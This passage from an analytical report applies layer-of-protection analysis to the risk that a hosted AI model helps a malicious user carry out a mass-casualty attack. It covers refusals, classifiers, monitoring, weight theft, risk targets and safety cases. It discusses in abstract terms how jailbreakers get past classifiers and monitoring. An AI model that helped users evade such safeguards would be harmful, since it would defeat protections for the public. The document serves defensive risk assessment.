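The chance that help leads to harm matters most because it applies to every line. Among the company's own safeguards, monitoring matters most because it applies to two lines. Upgrading the classifier to cut the first layer's PFD to 0.01 would be a large technical achievement, but it would lower the total by less than half.

Monitoring's PFD could also rise tenfold, from 0.1 to 1, without any malfunction. This would happen if its only warnings came from the classifiers, because a user who got past the classifiers would also get past the monitoring. Even with a separate source of warnings, a PFD of 0.1 is hard to achieve. In the earlier example, where bans kept out only half the people who received one, the PFD was 0.595. Using that figure here would make the total 0.012.

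Experts disagree more about the number of attackers than about their chance of success, so a hundredfold error in the estimated number of attempts may be as plausible as a threefold error in a tested probability of failure on demand (PFD).

The theft line looks unimportant, but the analyst has probably understated it. The sheet treats a theft as one person receiving help once. If the thief publishes the weights, ten people a year might use them for five years, with nothing in their way. The chance that at least one of those 50 people causes the harm is:

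1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.39

If every theft ended in publication, the line would rise from 0.0001 to 0.0039 attacks a year, more than the other two lines combined.

### Targets in other industries and in AI

Whether one attack in 480 years is acceptable depends on the target frequency. Other industries have such figures. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, and *Affirmative safety* (2024) give these examples:

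| Field | Limit |
|---|---|
| American aviation | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing: at most once in a billion flight hours |
| American nuclear reactors | Damage to the core: less than once in 10,000 years |
| British nuclear plants | Death of a member of the public: unacceptable above 10⁻⁴ a year for each plant, broadly acceptable below 10⁻⁶ |

AI has very few comparable figures for tolerable risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) gives one illustrative limit of at most a 10% chance each year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It also reports that no AI developer explicitly states its tolerance in this form. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer's policy a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance, partly because the policy refers to "severe" harm without defining it. The California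 and New York laws define the size of a catastrophe but not how often one would be acceptable.

The strict total is about 48 times lower than the 10% example and 21 times higher than the limit for reactor core damage. Both comparisons are imperfect, since damage to a reactor core or a power grid may kill nobody, but they show that the choice of target can decide whether the model passes. *Affirmative safety* also describes a standard scale on which failures that occur more often than once in 1,000 years are "frequent" and those that occur less often than once in ten million years are "incredible". On this scale, the attack is "frequent" according to the strict sheet and borderline "incredible" according to the generous one.

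#### One person's risk and society's risk

The type of target matters as well as its level. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) distinguishes individual risk, the yearly chance that one particular person dies, from societal risk, which concerns events that kill many people.

Suppose each attack on the strict sheet kills 1,000 people, for an average of 2.1 deaths a year. Spread over eight billion people, that is an annual risk of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per person, thousands of times below the level that British nuclear regulators call broadly acceptable. The model would therefore meet a target for individual risk even though a mass killing would be likely within a few centuries, so a misuse LOPA needs a target for the frequency of attacks.

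*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* considers a physics experiment for which other researchers had put the chance of catastrophe at no more than 2 × 10⁻⁸. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people now alive, that probability would mean 160 expected deaths. Yet hardly anyone worries about a typical American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack, which is comparable. The paper argues that if it would be wrong to run an experiment certain to kill 160 people, it is at least as wrong to accept the equivalent risk of a global catastrophe.

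#### Who should set the target

Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are the most legitimate choice to set the risk limit. Setting it means deciding how to weigh a model's benefits against its harms, how much safeguards may cost, and what to do when the estimates are uncertain. These decisions are made on behalf of people who might die in an attack, and a company that profits from the model is badly placed to make them alone. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* points to aviation, where the regulator sets the limit, and advises AI developers to consult the public and seek guidance from regulators in the meantime.

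*Safety Co-Option* warns that, without a level of risk that society has accepted, developers can choose thresholds that nobody can verify and still appear to comply with established safety practice. A company could reduce this danger by publishing its target before it fills in the sheet, because a company that estimates the risk first can pick a target that its model meets. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard process with the same order, in which an organisation sets its criteria during planning and estimates the risk later.

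Clymer and colleagues suggest that the developer aim to make the protected model no riskier than a less capable model without protections. This target is easier to explain than a bare frequency, but someone still has to estimate the weaker model's risk and decide that it was acceptable.

#### From a target to a capability limit

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk targets mainly to help set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs more protection. The strict sheet can be run backwards for this purpose. It has 0.21 people a year receiving substantial help. If the target is one attack in 1,000 years, the highest acceptable chance that help leads to harm is:

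0.001 ÷ 0.21 = 0.0048

The company would need better safeguards before releasing a model whose help led to harm in more than about 1 in 200 cases. It would then have to work out which test results correspond to that rate, which is a hard problem.

No extra layer on the hosted service can meet a target of 10⁻⁴, because the theft line alone already reaches it. Dividing the target by the total, as analysts do for a fuel tank, gives a PFD of 0.048 for one further layer, which can mislead here.

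### The sheet in a safety case

The company could use the strict sheet in a safety case to support a claim such as "Over the next six months, the rate at which our hosted model leads to attacks that kill more than 50 people will be below the target." Jackson and colleagues describe how the risk model supplies estimates and the safety case organises them into an argument for a decision.

The claim holds only while the assumptions behind the sheet do, so the company should record what would invalidate each one:

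| Assumption | Possible evidence | What would invalidate it |
|---|---|---|
| Only three threats matter | A hazard study by people who know the service | The company starts to offer fine-tuning, or a rival copies the model by distillation |
| Ten unskilled and one skilled attempt a year | Past cases and expert estimates | Staff catch 30 genuine attackers in one year |
| Refusals and classifiers stop nine in ten unskilled users | 29 independent test projects with no failures | A new model version, or a public jailbreak that works |
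| Monitoring stops nine in ten attackers and fails independently | Unannounced drills | A route into the model that nobody logs |
| One attempted theft in 100 years | Records of intrusions and intelligence about thieves | Two serious attempts in one year |
| Help leads to harm in 1% of cases | Laboratory trials and expert estimates | A more capable model, or a trial in which more novices succeed |

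The last assumption is the weakest. The 2026 trial with novices gave some support for a figure of 0.13 for laboratory work with mid-2025 models. To justify 0.01, the company would have to show that the steps the trial left out, such as obtaining equipment and carrying out the attack, together succeed less than 8% of the time. It would also need evidence that the 0.13 still holds for its own model.

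The company would have to argue why the evidence in the sheet supports its safety claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published AI safety case for omitting this step and placing evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. In the misuse LOPA, the company would have to explain why 29 test projects represent real attackers and why the monitoring does not depend on the classifiers.

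Feakins and colleagues also object that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of release. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not merely because it passed its final tests. A LOPA of the hosted service has the same narrow focus. If the company filtered dangerous material out of the training data, the sheet shows this only as a lower chance that the model's help leads to harm. The safety case should therefore cover development, release and later operation, with a log of each hazard and who is responsible for reducing it.

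Someone also has to accept the remaining risk, and safety engineers call this person or organisation the risk owner. Under the British principle of reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable, the owner may stop adding safeguards only when the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Without these duties, Feakins and colleagues warn, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document used to approve whatever the company already planned to do. The safety report at Buncefield had much the same problem.

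### When LOPA is the wrong method

LOPA works well when there are few threats, the layers are independent, and a single number can represent everything that happens after the top event. Misuse of an AI model can violate each of these conditions.

#### Shared faults

Suppose a wrong setting switches off classifiers and monitoring together for 2% of attackers, and the company's tests never covered it. In a fault tree, the analyst places that setting beneath both layers. The chance that both fail against an unskilled user is then:

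0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.030

Against a skilled jailbreaker, the monitoring's probability of failure on demand (PFD) rises from 0.1 to 0.118. One fault that has no column in the LOPA raises the total to 0.0043 attacks a year, about double the strict figure.

#### Several routes to the same step

Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection. An attacker must complete every stage, but can complete some of them by more than one route. Assigning such a stage a single small probability understates the risk.

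Suppose there are three ways to obtain the material and each works 10% of the time. An attacker who tries all three independently has a 27% chance:

1 − 0.9³ = 0.27

Suppose order screening makes one route ten times harder. The chance falls only to 20%, because the other two routes are still open. The analyst took a tenfold credit for screening on the generous sheet, but the correct credit in this example is about 1.4-fold.

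#### Outcomes of different sizes

If several barriers limit the harm, the analyst may need an event tree. Ordinary event trees also assume independent layers, so Jahanian developed a method for barriers that share equipment. The analyst lists every combination of working and broken parts, then calculates how likely each one is and how bad the accident would be. A road tunnel with ten parts had 1,024 combinations. The same approach would suit health services whose early warning and treatment rely on the same laboratories.

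#### Inputs that move together

The strict sheet has six inputs, and any pair might be linked. Jackson and colleagues note that the number of pairs grows quickly, from ten with five inputs to 45 with ten. They say that most current AI risk models assume independent inputs and that this assumption is rarely justified. A more capable model, for example, could give more dangerous help and attract more attackers.

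A Bayesian network can represent these links. It is a diagram of causes and effects in which each factor's probability depends on the factors that feed into it, and the analyst can update it as evidence arrives. But a standard network cannot contain loops, which makes it hard to model attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. The network also needs many more probabilities, most of which experts would have to guess.

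#### Probabilistic risk assessment

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a fuller study that looks for all the important accident sequences, estimates the likelihood and severity of each, and tracks the uncertainty throughout. A 1975 American study of nuclear reactors was the first large one to combine fault trees and event trees this way. This was possible because engineers could list a reactor's parts and the ways they fail.

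In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain that this is harder for AI because nobody can divide a neural network into components with known failure rates, and its behaviour can change with fine-tuning or a new release. Their version of probabilistic risk assessment starts with the system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it can access and the parts of society it could affect. Assessors trace paths from these features to possible harms, and from harms back to the features that would make them possible. This could reveal a threat missing from a company's bowtie.

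Wisakanto and colleagues also advise assessors to estimate risks in broad bands, such as powers of ten, where there is little or no historical data. The strict result would then be "between once in 100 and once in 1,000 years", which is fairer than 2.1 × 10⁻³ because the exact figure suggests that the analyst could tell it apart from 2.5 × 10⁻³.

### Whether the number can inform a decision

Critics can make a strong case from the strict sheet itself. If all six inputs were ten times better, the total would be 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ attacks a year. If all were ten times worse, it would be 11 a year. The highest value is about five million times the lowest, and the absence of any such catastrophe so far rules out only the top of the range.

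More detail may not help. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop were sceptical of complex models built on poor data, which can give a false impression of accuracy. Koessler and colleagues add that a risk target gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. The generous sheet shows how easily they could do so, because each additional credit lowers the estimated risk tenfold and none requires an obvious lie.

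On the other side, Koessler and colleagues observe that a company accepts some level of risk whenever it releases a model, whether or not it writes that level down. They argue that risk estimates should inform decisions but not determine them, at least until the estimates become more reliable.

The estimate is more informative when it is far from the target. If the target is 10⁻⁷, the company would miss it even if all six inputs were ten times better than it thinks, because 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ is still 21 times too high. With a target of 10⁻³, a modest change to one input could reverse the result, so the company should not decide on the basis of the sheet alone.

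Anterola and colleagues treat their own cyber estimates in this way. Using values they chose, they calculate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in damage, compared with a reference level of $1 billion. The estimate depends on the world's total losses from cybercrime, which could be from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Even at the lowest figure, the added damage is about $14 billion, so they are confident that public access exceeds the reference level. For restricted access, they say the answer depends on the inputs and make no firm claim.

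That confidence is limited because varying the total losses does not test the other chosen values, and most of the estimated damage comes from many small crimes rather than one catastrophe. The paper therefore proposes a trigger for stronger safeguards that does not depend on the dollar figures. It applies once a model can sometimes complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget. GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview in six of ten. A company can use a trigger like this without agreeing on how often attacks will happen, but cannot use it to determine how much protection is enough.

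As in the earlier ban example, the company can compare improvements without knowing how many attackers there are. On the strict sheet, a tenfold improvement in monitoring always reduces the risk more than a tenfold improvement in refusals and classifiers. The ranking would change only if the company had listed the wrong layers on the lines.

The company can check part of the calculation without waiting for a catastrophe. The chance that at least one malicious user receives substantial help in a given year is 19% on the strict sheet and 0.01% on the generous one. A confirmed case in the first year would be about 1,900 times more likely under the strict assumptions, and would make the generous sheet very hard to defend. A year with no confirmed case would be much weaker evidence, because even under the strict assumptions about four years in five would have no case, and the company's staff could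 have missed one.
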